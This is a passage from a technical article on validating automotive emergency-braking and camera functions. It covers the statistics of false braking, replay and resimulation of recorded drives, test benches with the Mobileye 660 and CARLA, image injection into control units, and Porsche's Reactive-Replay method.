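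The formula also assumes a constant rate and independent events. A test car that passes the same bridge every morning covers many kilometres but encounters few new causes of false braking. If the bridge triggers the brake, it may do so every day.

Testers could use a shorter drive to estimate how often the function predicts collisions that never happen. These false predictions are more frequent than unnecessary braking, because the function brakes for only some of them. Multiplying their rate by the share that leads to braking gives the rate of unnecessary braking. But testers also have to estimate that share, and simulations cited in the review show that this takes additional data.

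### Reusing the kilometres after a software change

Replay lets engineers record sensor data once and run every new software version on the same recordings, using as many computers as they have. Without it, each version would need its own 300,000 km of driving. Engineers first have to show that the software behaves in replay as it does in the car. Open-loop replay is enough here because the main question is whether the function intervenes at all.

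The recordings lose much of their value when the hardware changes. A camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have captured different images, and even another vehicle's vibration can affect the measurements. Traffic also changes, so old recordings gradually become less representative of the roads where the new system will drive.

The N in the formula should include only kilometres in which the function received all the data it needs. Helmich, Rand and Tamke (2026), in *How Quality Metrics Reduced AEB Resimulation Failures from 73% to 3%*, describe fleet recordings in which the cameras and radar ran without interruption but the vehicle's speed signal was missing for tens of minutes. Without the speed, an emergency brake can't calculate a time to collision. In one batch, over 70 per cent of the replay jobs failed. Splitting the recordings into 30-second segments and replaying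 only those in which no required signal was absent for more than a second brought the failure rate below 3 per cent. The figures come from that batch alone, and Helmich and his co-authors work for Applied Intuition, which sells the software for this. If a replay tool let such gaps through, they would also affect the bound, because they would count as kilometres without false braking even though the function could not have braked.

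A more serious problem arises when engineers tune the software on the same recordings they use to test it. Suppose the first version brakes falsely 12 times in a library of 300,000 km, or 4 times per 100,000 km. Engineers change the software until none of the 12 events triggers the brake. The next replay shows no false activations, so the 3/N rule seems to put the rate below 1 per 100,000 km. But the engineers kept making changes until they got this result, so it doesn't show whether the changes help anywhere else. If half of the changes each work only for one particular bridge or parked lorry, the rate on new roads may still be about 2 per 100,000 km, twice the supposed upper limit.

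Repeated testing weakens the bound even if nobody looks at individual events. A function whose true rate of unnecessary braking is exactly 1 per 100,000 km passes one test in twenty by luck. If ten such versions each get a new 300,000 km test, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. Engineers can guard against this by keeping some recordings out of development, but these recordings also gradually lose their independence if the results decide which version goes forward.

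Li Auto, a Chinese car maker, tests emergency braking with both held-out recordings and new driving. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to decide when to brake. They kept 6,000 safe but misleading scenarios of 15 seconds each, 25 hours in total, out of the training data. The score for these scenarios is based on how much speed the car loses through unnecessary braking. The older rule-based function scored 96.2 out of 100 and the new one 97.7, so the average loss of speed fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per cent. Because people picked the scenarios for being misleading, the score can't be converted into a rate of unnecessary braking per kilometre.

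The new function then ran in customers' cars for 10 million km in shadow mode, in which it makes decisions but can't apply the brakes. Experts reviewed every activation, and justified ones outnumbered false ones by more than 100 to 1. Shadow mode is open-loop like replay, but it uses current hardware and new traffic that the engineers can't have tuned the function on. If there had been no false activations, the upper limit on their rate would have been 0.03 per 100,000 km. Wang and his co-authors publish only the ratio, not the number of false activations, and the ratio also improves when a function brakes more often for real dangers.

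### 358 braking demands in drone recordings

Both the bound and the ratio require someone to decide which activations were false. Betschinske and Peters tried to replace human judgement with a fixed rule. They replayed drone recordings of German traffic to their simplified braking function. Its thresholds, 1.6 seconds for moderate braking and 0.6 seconds for maximum braking, come from PRE-SAFE, a commercial system introduced in 2009.

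The drones recorded all traffic in view, so every car could serve as the ego vehicle. The function produced 358 braking demands. In 108 of them, the ego vehicle or the other road user disappeared from the recording before the predicted collision, mostly because it left the area that the drone covered. The remaining 250 were distributed as follows:

| Type of road (data set) | Moderate braking | Maximum braking | Distance driven by cars |
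|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways (highD) | 0 | 0 | 35,961 km |
| Motorway exits (exiD) | 0 | 14 | 20,776 km |
| Roundabouts (rounD) | 59 | 7 | 1,101 km |
| Intersections (inD) | 150 | 19 | 602 km |
| Roads on a campus (uniD) | 1 | 0 | 124 km |

At intersections, the function requested braking about every 3.6 km, which no driver would tolerate. Betschinske and Peters designed it to be simple and easy to follow, and they needed it mainly to generate activations to classify.

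They excluded another 46 events because of possible errors in the data. In 38 of these, the rectangles representing the two road users overlapped in the recording, as if they had collided. In five, a road user moved implausibly, for instance by drifting or accelerating suddenly. In the other three, at least one human labeller reported an overlap that was really a close pass. In total, they excluded 43 per cent of the original 358 events because of problems with the recordings, which left 204.

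### Would there have been a collision?

The rule treats a braking demand as justified if a collision would have happened had the ego vehicle not slowed down. The recording can't show this directly, because the driver may have braked. Betschinske and Peters therefore reconstruct what would have happened without the driver's braking:

1. When the function demands braking, the software saves its prediction and the recorded movements over the following seconds, up to the five-second prediction horizon.
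2. It assumes that the other road user moves exactly as recorded. In such a short time, Betschinske and Peters consider it unlikely that the ego vehicle's behaviour would make much difference to a road user ahead.
3. It keeps the ego vehicle on its recorded path, including any steering, but replaces its speed. The car continues with the acceleration it had at the moment of the prediction, as if the driver weren't paying attention.
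4. It compares the positions of the two rectangles over time. If they touch in this reconstruction but didn't touch in the recording, the prediction was true. Otherwise it counts as false.

Suppose a car approaches a roundabout at a steady 18 km/h, and another car is waiting 7.5 metres ahead. The time to collision is 1.5 seconds, so the function demands moderate braking. The waiting car then pulls away at 2 m/s². In the reconstruction, the gap shrinks to 1.25 metres after 2.5 seconds and then grows again, so the collision prediction was false. If the waiting car had pulled away at only 1 m/s², the rectangles would have touched after 1.8 seconds and the prediction would have been true.

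Because the method keeps the driver's steering, it classifies braking for an obstacle as false if the driver steered round it. This is appropriate when the driver had planned to steer round the obstacle, but the method also classifies the braking as false when the driver swerved at the last moment because of the danger. Betschinske and Peters accept this because they want errors to make the function look worse rather than better. For the same reason, the rule would have classified the 38 events with overlapping rectangles as false.

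The rule classified 36 of the 204 predictions as true and 168 as false. Three people with automotive engineering backgrounds also judged each event from an overhead replay. They rated on a five-point scale whether they would have wanted the car to intervene, whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have followed without braking, and whether the activation was justified. On the last question, all three gave the same answer in 73 per cent of events. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Values from 0.67 to 0.80 are usually considered acceptable.

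The labellers then saw the rule's classification and rated how far they agreed with it. At least one labeller was neutral or disagreed for only 15 of the 168 false predictions, but for 21 of the 36 true ones. Those 15 false predictions all involved passing another road user closely. By the median of their three ratings, the labellers agreed with about 98 per cent of the false predictions and 94 per cent of the true ones. These figures may overstate agreement, because people may be inclined to accept a classification they have just seen. The answers they gave beforehand are better evidence. On average, these differed less from the rule than from each other, although one labeller, who often chose a middle answer, was closer to the other two than to the rule.

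The disputed true predictions show a weakness in the rule. In 18 of the 21, the ego vehicle was still accelerating or had just begun to brake gently, and changing its acceleration by much less than 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision, a correction an attentive driver would hardly have noticed making. In the other three, the reconstructed car crossed the other road user's path more than a second later than predicted. In these cases the rule makes the function look better than it should, which is the kind of error it was supposed to avoid. Betschinske and Peters suggest also measuring how dangerous the reconstructed situation is, and don't recommend replacing human labellers entirely yet.

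Human labellers also make mistakes and disagree. The three people had to flag overlapping rectangles. Each found between 50 and 97 per cent of them, and all three missed the same one. At Li Auto, Wang and his colleagues found that labellers with different tolerances for risk disagreed most about moments close to the point where the brake should trigger. They trained a first model on about a million short labelled excerpts, then stopped relying on the labels of about 70,000 that the model got wrong.

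The drone study replays object tracks, so it tests decisions but not perception. Its 168 false predictions come mainly from assuming that road users will keep moving as they are. Engineers need recordings from the camera or radar to find false braking caused by those sensors.

### No braking in 35,961 km of motorway

The function didn't brake once in the highD recordings, although it predicted many collisions there. With N = 35,961 km, the upper limit on the false activation rate is about 8 per 100,000 km, or one per 12,000 km. This is a weak result for more than half of the study's kilometres, and it applies only to similar roads. The drones filmed six straight stretches of motorway, each about 420 metres long. A car at 110 km/h crosses such a stretch in 14 seconds, so the data consist of tens of thousands of very short drives, mostly in steady traffic.

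Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, tested whether such recordings could at least be used to simulate crashes. They selected situations from highD in which the car ahead braked at 2 m/s² or more and the following car was at most five seconds behind. From the moment the car ahead began to brake, they kept the following car at constant speed, as if its driver were asleep. This produced 378 crashes. In another 361 situations, the recorded stretch of road ended before the cars could collide.

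They did the same with 131 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded 3,247 drivers over almost 80 million km. For comparison, they used 134 real motorway rear-end crashes from GIDAS, the German crash investigation. They then simulated all the crashes with each of two emergency braking systems. The basic system brakes just before it becomes too late to stop. The other waits until the driver can no longer comfortably steer round the car ahead, which should reduce false activations.

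| | Real crashes (GIDAS) | Made from near-crashes (SHRP2) | Made from everyday driving (highD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of crashes | 134 | 131 | 378 |
| Speed difference of at most 10 km/h at the start | 13% | 75% | 89% |
| Crashes left with the basic brake | 22 (16%) | 12 (9%) | 11 (3%) |
| Crashes left with the brake that waits | 34 (25%) | 20 (15%) | 41 (11%) |

Crashes generated from everyday driving are too easy a test of emergency braking. Almost all of them begin with one car following another at a similar speed, whereas many real crashes begin with a car approaching much slower or stationary traffic. The generated crashes also had much lower impact speeds. Part of this difference comes from the choice of data, because GIDAS includes only crashes with a suspected injury and most of the SHRP2 near-crashes didn't happen on motorways. Even so, a manufacturer that tested the basic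 brake only on crashes generated from highD would conclude that it fails to prevent 3 per cent of crashes, when it fails to prevent 16 per cent of real ones.

Olleja and colleagues also ran both brakes on the original recordings, in which nobody crashed, and counted every activation as false. In the 378 situations from highD, the basic brake intervened four times, always below 3 m/s in a traffic jam. Betschinske and Peters's function never braked in the same data set, so whether a recording appears free of false activations depends partly on the function under test. In the 131 near-crashes, the basic brake intervened 28 times and the brake that waits intervened about 25 times. Olleja and colleagues point out that some of these interventions may have been appropriate, because the situations were dangerous. Under Betschinske and Peters's rule, many of them might well count as true, since all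 131 near-crashes end in a collision if the following driver doesn't brake.

Recordings are even less suited to finding missed activations. The 80 million km of SHRP2 contain 125 rear-end crashes, or about one per 640,000 km. At that rate, 300,000 km of recordings, enough to show that false activations are rare, would contain half a crash on average. Testers can look for near-crashes instead, but they have to compute what would have happened if the driver had reacted later or the system had braked. For this reason, some campaigns combine real and simulated runs in one estimate.

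### False braking in London buses

False braking is particularly harmful in a bus because standing passengers can fall. Gong and Wang's master's thesis analyses data from a production system, including its radar and camera output. The data came from 20 Volvo city buses on regular routes in London between December 2023 and May 2026. The emergency brake ran in shadow mode, so the buses recorded its decisions without acting on them.

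The 3,160 recordings contained 123 braking events at speeds above 10 km/h. Following criteria from Transport for London, Gong and Wang classified an event as false if it met either of two conditions:

- The time to collision was above a threshold, which is the larger of 1.4 seconds and the bus's speed in metres per second divided by 6. At 36 km/h, this is 1.67 seconds.
- The driver didn't brake within 1.2 seconds of the system's decision.

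They classified 63 events (51 per cent) as false. Of these, 21 met only the first condition, 21 only the second and 21 both. When they ignored acceleration in calculating the time to collision, the result for the first condition changed for 19 events, but the share of false events stayed almost the same.

The second condition is based on whether the driver also brakes. If so, the danger was probably real, but the driver may instead be braking for a bus stop or a red light just as the system reacts to something that isn't there. In 60 of the 123 events, the analysis found no radar target ahead of the bus. Without a target there is no time to collision, so the first condition can't apply and the classification depends only on whether the driver was braking. Gong and Wang's rule classified 43 of these 60 events as true for that reason. If all 43 were false, the share of false events would be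 86 per cent instead of 51. However, the road may not have been clear in all 60 events, because the analysis may have failed to identify an object that the system detected.

The thesis also reports that the driver was already braking in 93 per cent of the true events but in only 29 per cent of the false ones. This difference largely follows from the second condition, so it can't confirm that the classification is right. The 24 events in which drivers pressed the accelerator are better evidence, because those drivers presumably saw no danger. The rule classified 23 of these events as false.

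False braking events were unevenly distributed across the buses. One bus accounted for 37 of the 123 braking events and 27 of the 63 false ones, while six buses had no braking events. One of those six contributed 263 recordings, about as many as the bus with 37 events. A single rate for the whole fleet would therefore be misleading, and the 3/N bound, which assumes a constant rate, would be too low for some buses. The difference could come from the routes, the drivers or the sensors.

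Video would have settled many of the doubtful cases, but it was available for only one of the 123 events. That video showed a real danger, which matched the rule's result. For the 60 events without a radar target, Gong and Wang had only the sensors' processed output, so they couldn't check whether anything had been in front of the bus.

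## A production camera tested on a laboratory bench

Tests that use drone tracks or object lists bypass the camera, so engineers have to show it images to find out whether it recognises a road sign or a lane marking. In his doctoral thesis at AGH University in Krakow, Jabłoński tested a Mobileye 660 this way. This windscreen camera, made for cars built without driver assistance, reads speed limit signs, detects lane markings and calculates the time to collision. Legal restrictions ruled out using a camera from a production car, but the Mobileye 660 sends its detections over an open data bus, where he could record them.

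### The bench in Krakow

An aluminium frame holds the camera in front of a computer monitor, which shows a road from the CARLA simulator. The image has to fill the camera's field of view, with the horizon and the middle of the road where the camera would see them from behind a windscreen. Jabłoński aligned the camera using the manufacturer's calibration software.

To work as it does in a car, the camera needs messages from the car as well as moving images. A program called CANoe simulates these messages, which include the speed and the state of the indicators. Without the indicator state, the camera can't tell a deliberate lane change from a mistake. *Multisensory Testing Framework for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems* (2021), a paper on an earlier version of the bench, adds that the camera calculates how far ahead it can see the lane markings only while the speed is above zero.

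A third program, Morphee, comes from engine testing. It controls the test and can log data every millisecond. It runs on an ordinary Windows PC but has its own processor cores, so other programs can't delay it.

### 408 detections of two signs

The first experiment was open-loop. Jabłoński recorded a nine-second drive in CARLA past two speed limit signs, one for 30 km/h and one for 60, and played it to the camera repeatedly for half an hour. He expected about 400 detections and logged 408, all correct. The extra eight probably came from the clip being slightly shorter than nine seconds or the run slightly longer than half an hour.

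This is good evidence that the camera accepts rendered signs and that the bench works reliably. But the test repeated the same two signs in the same light about 200 times, so it is only weak evidence of how well the camera reads signs in general.

Jabłoński also checked how accurately the bench records time by comparing Morphee's clock with a separate clock in the bus hardware. The two drifted apart by about 1 millisecond per minute, reaching 31 milliseconds by the end. After he corrected for the drift, Morphee logged each detection less than 3 milliseconds after the bus hardware registered it. Those 3 milliseconds don't include the time the camera takes to recognise a sign, because the monitor, the camera's exposure and its image processing all come before the bus hardware registers a detection.

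### Steering by the camera's lane markings

The second experiment ran in a closed loop. The Mobileye 660 warns when the car leaves its lane but doesn't steer, so Jabłoński wrote his own lane-keeping function and ran it in Morphee.

Every 60 milliseconds, the camera describes each lane marking as a curve:

y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³

Here x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side. The first two coefficients give the marking's position and direction, and the other two describe how it bends. From the left and right curves, the function calculates a target point in the middle of the lane. It then finds the circle that leads from the car's rear axle to that point, and turns the wheels to follow it:

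radius = (x² + y²) ÷ 2y

steering angle = arctan(wheelbase ÷ radius)

For a target 40 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left, the radius is 401 metres. A car with a wheelbase of 3 metres needs to turn its front wheels by about 0.4 degrees. CARLA moves the car accordingly and renders the next image, the camera detects the markings again, and the cycle repeats.

The 2021 version left out c₃ and kept the car in its lane up to about 50 km/h. Above that, the car began to weave and missed sharper bends. The thesis version uses all four coefficients and corrects for the car's position in the lane. It drove straight sections without weaving above 80 km/h, but it still left the lane on sharper corners at higher speeds.

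Jabłoński suspects that the failures were caused by the camera's 80-metre view, the 60 milliseconds between updates, and a lag in the car's response to steering, which his function ignores. At 80 km/h, the car covers 1.3 metres between updates and 80 metres in 3.6 seconds. He didn't test these causes separately, and the failures may come partly from the bench, since delays in its renderer or monitor could have the same effect.

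He also let CARLA's autopilot drive while his function calculated steering commands that had no effect. The two steered similarly through the bends, but on one straight the function kept steering slightly left for about 20 seconds because the autopilot was driving to the right of the lane's centre. Like the second braking demand in the parked-van example, this is an artefact of open-loop testing.

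Jabłoński concludes that engineers could move such tests from the track to the bench. His experiments show that this is technically possible, but he didn't drive a real car through the same bends to see whether the camera would do equally well. His only comparison of real and simulated data used a laser scanner.

### Benches since Krakow

In *Prescan Extension Testing of an ADAS Camera*, Bartholomew, Guenther and colleagues (2023) first tested a Mobileye 6 on a track with dummy cars and pedestrians to measure how much its reactions normally vary. On the bench, they then showed it simulated scenes on a screen, with different road users and amounts of rain, and looked for late or missing reactions. They recommend these scenes for further track tests. This is a cautious use of the bench, since the screen itself may cause a late reaction.

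Cardozo and Hlavác built a similar bench with the CARLA simulator, a front camera and a vehicle bus. In *CARLA Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation Environment for Autonomous Driving* (2025), they report results comparable to the sensor's real-world performance.

Researchers in automated driving have connected CARLA directly to vehicle computers. The bench in *FaultGene* (2026) sends up to six camera streams to an embedded Nvidia computer, which returns control commands 100 times a second. In *vEDGAR* (2025), Gehrke, Brecht and colleagues tested whether CARLA could deliver data as fast as the sensors of a research vehicle at the Technical University of Munich. Camera images arrived every 52 milliseconds at best, close to the vehicle's 50. Laser scans arrived at least 113 milliseconds apart instead of 100, and data from one motion sensor arrived every 100 milliseconds instead of every 10.

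### Filming a screen or injecting the image

The Krakow bench shows its images to the camera on a screen, so the test includes the whole camera, with its lens and image sensor. The camera can run the same software as in a car. Reflections can spoil the image, so dSPACE, a maker of test equipment, puts the camera and screen in a closed, dark box.

The monitor limits what such a bench can test. *Closing a Critical Coverage Gap in ADAS/AD Camera Validation* (2023), from NI, another equipment maker, explains that modern image sensors combine several readings into a 20-bit brightness value, which can distinguish about a million levels. The white of an ordinary monitor is only about a thousand times as bright as its black. Headlights on a dark road therefore appear as white patches that don't dazzle the camera, and a night test on a screen leaves out much of what makes night driving difficult.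 Screens are also impractical for cars with many cameras.

The alternative is to inject digital image data directly into the processor that normally receives it from the image sensor. This avoids the limits of the monitor, but it also bypasses the lens and the sensor, so blur, distortion, noise and glare have to come from a model or from the original recording. If the model leaves out the glare of a dirty windscreen, for example, the test will not include it.

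Injecting images is difficult because the control unit checks its camera for faults. Images can carry checksums, frame counters and a record of the sensor's settings. If any of these is missing or wrong, the unit registers a fault and switches the function off. Many suppliers therefore offer test software without these checks, but it differs from the release software in customers' cars. To test the release software, the bench has to imitate the image sensor closely enough to pass every check.

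The unit also controls the sensor, measuring the brightness of each image and adjusting the exposure of the next. In the set-up from Vector's *Injection of Virtual Images*, the exposure commands go back to the simulated camera, which applies them to its next image. A recording can't respond to these commands because its exposure was set during the original drive. Replay is therefore a poor test of new exposure-control software, even if the images are real and the unit accepts them.

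### Replaying a drive into a control unit

A complete replay includes radar data and bus messages as well as images. The bench has to do the following:

1. **Start the unit.** The unit may need a certain start-up sequence before it accepts sensor data, and regular messages from other control units to stay on.
2. **Match the state of the recorded car.** If a recording begins at 80 km/h, a unit that has just started has no tracked objects and may still assume that the car is parked. The bench can set states such as the gear and ignition, but the unit has to build up its tracks from sensor data. Testers should therefore start the replay some time before the part they want to assess.
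3. **Keep all streams synchronised.** At a closing speed of 50 km/h, a delay of 100 milliseconds between camera and radar shifts an object by 1.4 metres. The unit may then see two objects, or reject a real one because the sensors disagree. Separate clocks are not good enough. With the drift measured in Krakow, two streams would be 63 milliseconds apart after an hour. dSPACE uses one hardware clock for all streams, which can come from 25 sensors or more, and keeps timing variations below 1 millisecond.
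4. **Remove and correct messages.** The recording includes messages from the original control unit, which the bench has to remove because the new unit sends its own. If engineers change a value in any other message, the bench has to recalculate its checksum.
5. **Renew the security codes.** Some units reject old messages to stop attackers from recording a valid command and sending it again later. A replay bench does exactly that, so it has to give each message a new, valid code as it sends it. Equipment from suppliers such as Elektrobit supports the common security protocols.
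6. **Record what the unit received.** A second logger lets engineers compare the injected data with the original recording. Without it, a missed activation might be due to a lost radar message rather than to the software.

Data can arrive late even when its timestamps look correct. Gehrke and colleagues found that when CARLA fell behind with its laser scans, it delivered them late with current timestamps, which made the delay hard to detect. Such an error could make a pedestrian appear in the wrong place without triggering a fault message.

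### Why recordings age

A new mounting position changes what the images mean to the software. On a flat road, a camera can estimate the distance to a car from the point where its tyres touch the ground:

distance = focal length × camera height ÷ pixels below the horizon

Suppose the recording comes from a camera 1.2 metres above the road, but the new car's camera is at 1.4 metres. Software set up for the new car would estimate a distance of 35 metres to a car that was really 30 metres away. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, this error adds 0.36 seconds to the estimated time to collision. Engineers can enter the old height for the replay, but then they are testing a set-up that the new car doesn't have.

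With other changes, the old images lack information that the new camera would capture, and no setting can restore it. Engineers can crop an old image to match a narrower lens or reduce its resolution, but they can't widen its view or recover missing detail. A camera mounted further to one side would also capture things hidden from the old one. Neural networks are also sensitive to small changes in their input, and Jabłoński considers data from an older version of a sensor useless for training them in most cases.

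The vehicle's electronics also change. In the 2025 conference talk *Validating perception and sensor fusion using reliable hardware-based data reprocessing*, Gregor Hordys of dSPACE describes major changes that engineers must make to recordings after updates to hardware, software or the vehicle's network. Message formats are easier to convert than images because engineers can look up the old and new definitions.

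For differences in colour and brightness, conversion is partly possible. Hospach, Mueller and colleagues, in *Simulation and Evaluation of Sensor Characteristics*, converted images from a Bumblebee stereo camera to look as if they came from a Sony α37. They first took a series of pictures with each camera at different exposure times to obtain its response curve, which relates the light reaching the sensor to the pixel value. They then photographed the same colour patches with both cameras to find the factors that convert one camera's colour channels into the other's. The conversion itself has three steps:

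1. Use the Bumblebee's response curve in reverse to turn each pixel value into an amount of light, and divide by the exposure time.
2. Convert the three colour channels together, because each camera separates colours differently. The new green value, for example, is 0.45 × green − 0.07 × red − 0.12 × blue.
3. Apply the Sony's exposure time and response curve to obtain the new pixel values.

On 180 test images of colour patches, the average error was below 3 brightness levels in every channel, and the largest single error was 23. The method fails where the original image is overexposed, because those pixels no longer show how bright the scene was. It also keeps the old sensor's noise.

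Hospach and his co-authors then mounted both cameras close together in a car and ran a traffic-sign program on about 6,000 frames:

| Images | Correct recognitions | Wrong recognitions |
|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee | 244 | 55 |
| Sony | 113 | 47 |
| Bumblebee converted to Sony | 79 | 42 |

They had trained the program on Bumblebee images, so it did much worse with the Sony. An engineer who tested it only on the old recordings would have expected 244 correct recognitions instead of 113. The converted images gave 79, which is much closer but 30 per cent too low. Hospach and his co-authors attribute the remaining difference to noise from the Bumblebee's small sensor. An engineer could use the conversion to predict that a new camera will cause problems, but it isn't accurate enough to measure that camera's recognition rate.

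### One bench for both methods

The same bench can run replay and simulation. In NI's *Replay and HIL AD Reference Architecture Theory of Operation*, the main difference is the source of the data. A server reads the data from files during replay, whereas in simulation it calculates the data and uses the control unit's commands to update the scene. The control unit and the equipment that imitates its sensors stay the same, so if the unit recognises a pedestrian in a recording but not in a simulated copy of the scene, the images are a more likely cause than the wiring or the computer.

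Some tests of camera software don't need the real hardware. *Virtual Testing of Front Camera Module* describes front-camera software that runs in a closed loop with a simulator on an ordinary Linux computer. Such a test can find errors in recognition or braking logic, but it can't show whether the software runs fast enough on the vehicle's own computer.

*From Code to Road* (2026) reports a delay of this kind. On a vehicle-in-the-loop bench for automated driving, a camera detected a person and triggered emergency braking. The trigger came later when a car-following function was also running, because the two competed for computing power.

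The bench can distort such a measurement. Gehrke and colleagues replaced the vehicle's sensor drivers, the programs that read sensor data, with their own software on the same computer. The original drivers used about 0.6 processor cores, while the replacements used 2.7. The computer still had enough capacity, and the car followed nearly the same path on empty streets as on streets full of cars and pedestrians. But the test couldn't reveal faults in the original drivers, because they weren't running.

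Testing electrical faults also requires real hardware. Vector sells an adapter that can interrupt the camera's cable, short-circuit it or change its current during a replay. Engineers can also alter the control messages between the camera and the unit. They can then check whether the unit detects the fault and switches off the function safely, or keeps using the last good image.

The main drawback of a bench is that it is slow. The control unit runs in real time, so a single bench would have to run continuously for about eight months to replay the 6,000 hours of driving in the false-braking example. Most manufacturers will therefore have to choose which recordings to run on the real unit.

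## Recorded drives altered after the fact: earlier braking and inserted vehicles

Engineers have to alter a recorded drive to find out what would have happened after the system under test first brakes or steers differently from the recorded driver. In closed-loop resimulation, they change the ego vehicle's actions and compute how the situation would have developed. They can also change the sensor data, for instance by adding a stationary car or heavy rain to the recorded images. In both cases, a simulator generates the altered part and the rest comes from the recording. Most of the difficulties arise in combining the two.

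### Braking half a second earlier

Suppose a driver brakes from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² in a recording, and new software brakes equally hard but 0.5 seconds earlier. By the time the recorded driver starts to brake, the simulated car is 0.75 metres behind its recorded position and 3 m/s slower. From then on both cars slow down at the same rate, so the simulated car stays 3 m/s slower and falls further behind:

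distance behind the recording = ½ × a × d² + a × d × t

Here a is the deceleration, d is how much earlier the software brakes, and t is the time since the recorded driver began to brake. After one second the simulated car is 0.75 + 3 = 3.75 metres behind the recorded one. Once both cars have stopped, they are 6.9 metres apart.

The recorded images no longer match the simulated camera's position. If the recorded camera was 10 metres from a parked van after that second, the simulated camera is 13.75 metres away, and the van should look 27 per cent smaller than in the recording. A house 50 metres from the recorded camera should look only 7 per cent smaller. Engineers therefore can't correct the image by shrinking all of it equally.

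Testers could instead use the image recorded about 0.4 seconds earlier, when the recorded car was at the simulated car's current position. That image shows the road and the parked van correctly, but a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s would appear 0.6 metres behind where he should be.

The recorded movements of other road users also become invalid, because they were reacting to a car that braked later. Suppose another car was following 15 metres behind the ego vehicle at the same speed, and its driver began to brake equally hard 0.8 seconds after the ego vehicle's brake lights came on. In the recording, the follower stops 3.9 metres behind. If the ego vehicle brakes half a second earlier and the follower still moves as recorded, the follower hits it. A real driver with the same reaction time would have responded to the earlier brake lights and again stopped 3.9 metres behind.

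Traffic ahead usually causes smaller errors, because drivers react less to what happens behind them. Pedestrians are an exception. A pedestrian who waited at the kerb because the recorded car wasn't slowing down might step out if the simulated car brakes earlier.

### Resimulation with Volvo software

Liu (2018), in the Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis *Evaluation of Closed-Loop Resimulation Approach for Virtual Verification of Active Safety Functions*, tried the method on the braking function in Volvo's first-generation active safety software. The thesis covers situations where the driver fails to react and the car brakes itself. The software ran inside a simulation platform built in Simulink.

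The simulation first needed a brake model, which converts a braking demand into a deceleration. Errors in this model affect the result. At 50 km/h, a car whose brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than assumed stops 2.8 metres further on. Liu tuned the model to field tests of Volvo cars and checked it in open-loop resimulation. Open loop suits this step because engineers can compare the modelled deceleration with the measured one.

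Liu then closed the loop, so that the simulated car slowed down when the software braked. The first scenarios were simple rear-end approaches on a straight road, and Liu compared their results with field tests. Finally, Liu used a more complicated real route that Volvo had recorded for its work on automated driving. Liu converted it into a virtual scenario and ran the same method on it.

Liu calls the result promising. The straight-road tests are a minimum requirement, because they include no bends or surrounding traffic and Liu had already tuned the brake model to field tests. The real route is closer to what engineers want to resimulate, but on that route the thesis mainly shows that the method can run.

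Converting a drive into a virtual scenario lets the surroundings respond to the car, but the software then receives simulated sensor data. Park, Patil and colleagues (2020) at General Motors and the software company MathWorks took this approach in *Creating Driving Scenarios from Recorded Vehicle Data for Validating Lane Centering System* because their recordings, though plentiful, were often unsuitable for closed-loop control systems. Such a scenario keeps the road and traffic of the original drive, but it loses the glare or worn lane marking that may have caused the problem, unless somebody models it.

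Volvo Cars has since built a successor to this kind of platform for its automated-driving software. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how Volvo's engineers validate the platform against test-track runs.

### Reactive-Replay at Porsche

Porsche developed a cruise control that plans its speed in advance, using map data, a radar and a camera to save time and energy. Open-loop replay was of little use for developing it, because changes to the software usually alter the car's speed. Bach (2018), in *Methoden und Ansätze für die Entwicklung und den Test prädiktiver Fahrzeugregelungsfunktionen*, a doctoral thesis written with Porsche, solves this by asking what each input depends on:

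| Input to the function | What determines it | Where the simulation gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration, gear, engine torque | The function's own commands | A model of the powertrain and the vehicle |
| Gradient, speed limits, lane markings, map data, steering angle | Mainly the car's position on the route | The recording, looked up by position |
| Vehicles that the radar detects | The car's position and the other drivers | The recording, as sequences that start at a certain position |

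For inputs that depend on position, the software uses the value recorded at the last position the simulated car has passed. If the simulated car is faster than the recorded one, the software skips some values. Skipping hardly matters for a steering angle, which the car transmits every 10 to 20 milliseconds, but it could lose a message that the car sends only once. The software therefore keeps such messages in a queue and delivers them one at a time.

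Detected vehicles need more work, because a radar reports their positions relative to the car:

1. Before the simulation, the software adds the recorded car's position to that of each detected vehicle. This gives the vehicle's movement along the road.
2. It stores each uninterrupted detection as a sequence, together with the place where the recorded car was when the detection began.
3. When the simulated car reaches that place, the sequence starts and runs at its original pace.
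4. At every step, the software subtracts the simulated car's position to obtain the distance that the radar would have reported.

Suppose the recorded car detected a lorry 60 metres ahead when it passed a bridge. If the simulated car running the new software reaches the bridge five seconds later, the lorry still appears 60 metres ahead. If the simulated car then drives 2 m/s slower than the recorded one, the gap after ten seconds is 20 metres larger than in the recording.

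On a real road, a lorry travelling at 80 km/h would have been 111 metres further on by the time the slower car reached the bridge. Reactive-Replay therefore preserves each encounter but not the traffic as a whole. It is useful for testing how a cruise control approaches a lorry, but it can't show that careful driving would have avoided the encounter. Because each sequence starts separately, two vehicles that the radar first detected at different places can end up closer together or further apart than they really were.

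Bach lists several other limits. Recorded drivers don't react if the simulated car follows them too closely. A steering angle looked up by position changes faster when the car drives faster, so it may no longer match a separately recorded steering rate. The reconstructed objects deviate from the recorded ones, especially in their direction of movement.

These errors grow with the difference between the simulated and the recorded drive, so the software resets the simulated car to its recorded state when the difference exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set a high threshold to explore the effect of a new parameter and a lower one to check that an update hasn't changed anything by accident. A reset could spoil a test of emergency braking. In the example at 50 km/h, a threshold of 3 metres would return the car to its recorded position 0.75 seconds after the driver began to brake, before either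 car had stopped.

For comparison, Bach describes a method from the chip maker Nvidia that applies a similar reset to camera images. Nvidia tested a neural network that steers a car directly from the image. The recorded image was wider than the part the network used, so the test software could shift this part sideways when the simulated car drifted from its recorded path. The software reset the car once it was more than 1 metre off the path. This limit is sensible because nearby objects should move more than distant ones, so shifting the whole image by the same amount is correct only for objects at one distance.

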